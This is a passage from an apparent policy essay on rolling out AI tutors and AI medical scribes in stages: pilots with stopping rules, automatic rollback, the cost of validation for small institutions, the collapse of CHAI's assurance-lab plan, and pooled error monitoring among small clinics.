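The next stage is a pilot. The sample school board policy from the largest American teachers' union (NEA, 2025) would allow a pilot where research is lacking, if the district agrees to stop when the expected benefits don't appear. *Preparing Our Schools*, from the education policy group ExcelinEd, similarly recommends that states run supervised pilots of new tools, with independent reviews and a right for parents to opt out. New York's high-school pilots limit the number of pupils and, according to Illingworth's *My Six-Year-Old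 Told Me to Say No to AI* (2026), the minutes each may spend on a tool every week. An agreement to stop is especially useful if the district decides beforehand what result would end the pilot, since staff who have worked on a project for a year may find reasons to continue.

A small pilot offers much less protection than its size suggests unless the hospital also checks it more closely. Suppose a hospital's AI scribe writes some faulty notes, staff notice one in every 50 of them, and the hospital stops the scribe as soon as they notice one. On average, the scribe will have written 50 faulty notes by then, whether ten doctors use it or a thousand, though this takes longer with ten. If closer checking catches half of the faulty notes, the average falls to two. A small pilot also limits the damage when the hospital is slow to act, because fewer faulty notes accumulate between the discovery and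 the shutdown.

Software can shorten that last delay through automatic rollback, which restores the previous version when a measured error rate passes a set limit. A scribe could revert if doctors suddenly began correcting twice as many drug names. Rollback works only for faults a computer can count quickly, and only if the developer still offers the old version. It wouldn't recall letters patients had already received, and it would miss errors that doctors didn't correct.

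After an update, the institution should return to an earlier stage. But a small change may only require rerunning the old test cases, as Stanford does for fixed tasks in ChatEHR.

The evidence that staged release works is encouraging but indirect. Penda found and fixed problems during a gradual rollout, and the Boston clinic used AMIE with a physician watching every conversation. Neither study compared a staged release with an immediate one, so they can't show how much harm the stages prevented. A hospital chain could test this by randomly choosing which sites introduce the next update in stages and which introduce it all at once, with the same checks for serious errors at every site.

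### What a small school or hospital can afford

Much of the cost of a careful rollout is fixed. If a thorough test of a chatbot tutor costs £30,000, that is £100 per pupil in a school of 300 and 10p per pupil in a district of 300,000. Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* reports that Sanford Health, which runs 48 medical centres in the American Midwest, sends each new AI product to a committee and then has its own data analysts validate it. David Newman, a chief medical officer there, called this process very resource-intensive and hardly sustainable for smaller systems. In 2024 the head of the FDA, Robert Califf, said he didn't know of any American health system that could do all the validation needed.

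Small institutions also take longer to discover rare faults. If a scribe makes a dangerous error in one of every 2,000 notes, a hospital that produces 10,000 notes a month will have about five such errors in that time. A surgery that produces 500 will have about one every four months, and may treat it as an isolated mistake. By the earlier calculation, the surgery has more reason than the hospital to test first, but it is less able to afford the test.

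Mourão and Juliasse suggest that poorer health systems adopt their charter in three phases. The first requires only a statement of intended and excluded uses, a risk tier and a named responsible party. The second adds a way to override the chatbot and one safety measure for different groups of patients, and the third adds full logs and independent reviews. Many clinics could afford this phased approach, but it weakens the proposal because a clinic in the first phase would have someone to answer for the chatbot but no evidence that it works on local patients. The clinic would therefore fail the paper's conditions for earned delegation.

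Shared testing has a poor record in the United States, although it should solve the cost problem. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, planned a network of independent "assurance labs" but later scrapped it. In *Building Trust in Health AI*, CHAI had promised to publish the test results and to help rural clinics that lacked the expertise to test products themselves. Large health systems, including Mayo Clinic and Stanford, had pledged $1.25 million to the coalition, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

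Its chief executive, Brian Anderson, had expected doctors and nurses to be most interested in testing before purchase. "It wasn't, as things turned out," he said in remarks that DistilINFO reproduces. This could mean that hospitals don't value such tests, or that each hoped another would pay for them, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Hospitals may also have realised that laboratory tests can't show how their own staff would use a product.

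CHAI has since turned to certifying companies that offer testing and other services. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* quotes an estimate that one of these services could finish a validation in a week if all goes well. That would remove most of the delay that testing adds to a rollout, but a test that quick is likely to find fewer faults, and a small hospital would still need the money to buy it.

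Even well-funded organisations find safety assurance difficult. The US National Institutes of Health ran its own assurance pilots, and NIH (2026) reports that, without standard methods, investigators often relied on custom tools and spent much of their time on costly or duplicated resources. Standard test cases would help small institutions most, because they could reuse the cases without employing people to write them.

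In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched an AI certification open to any healthcare organisation, according to Fierce Healthcare. The certification covers the organisation, so it can't replace a test of a particular chatbot.

Small institutions could also share their monitoring without needing a laboratory. Twenty surgeries that each produce 500 notes a month would together match the output of the hospital in the example. If they used the same scribe and pooled their error reports, they would have about five dangerous errors a month to learn from, and one safety officer could look for the pattern for all of them.
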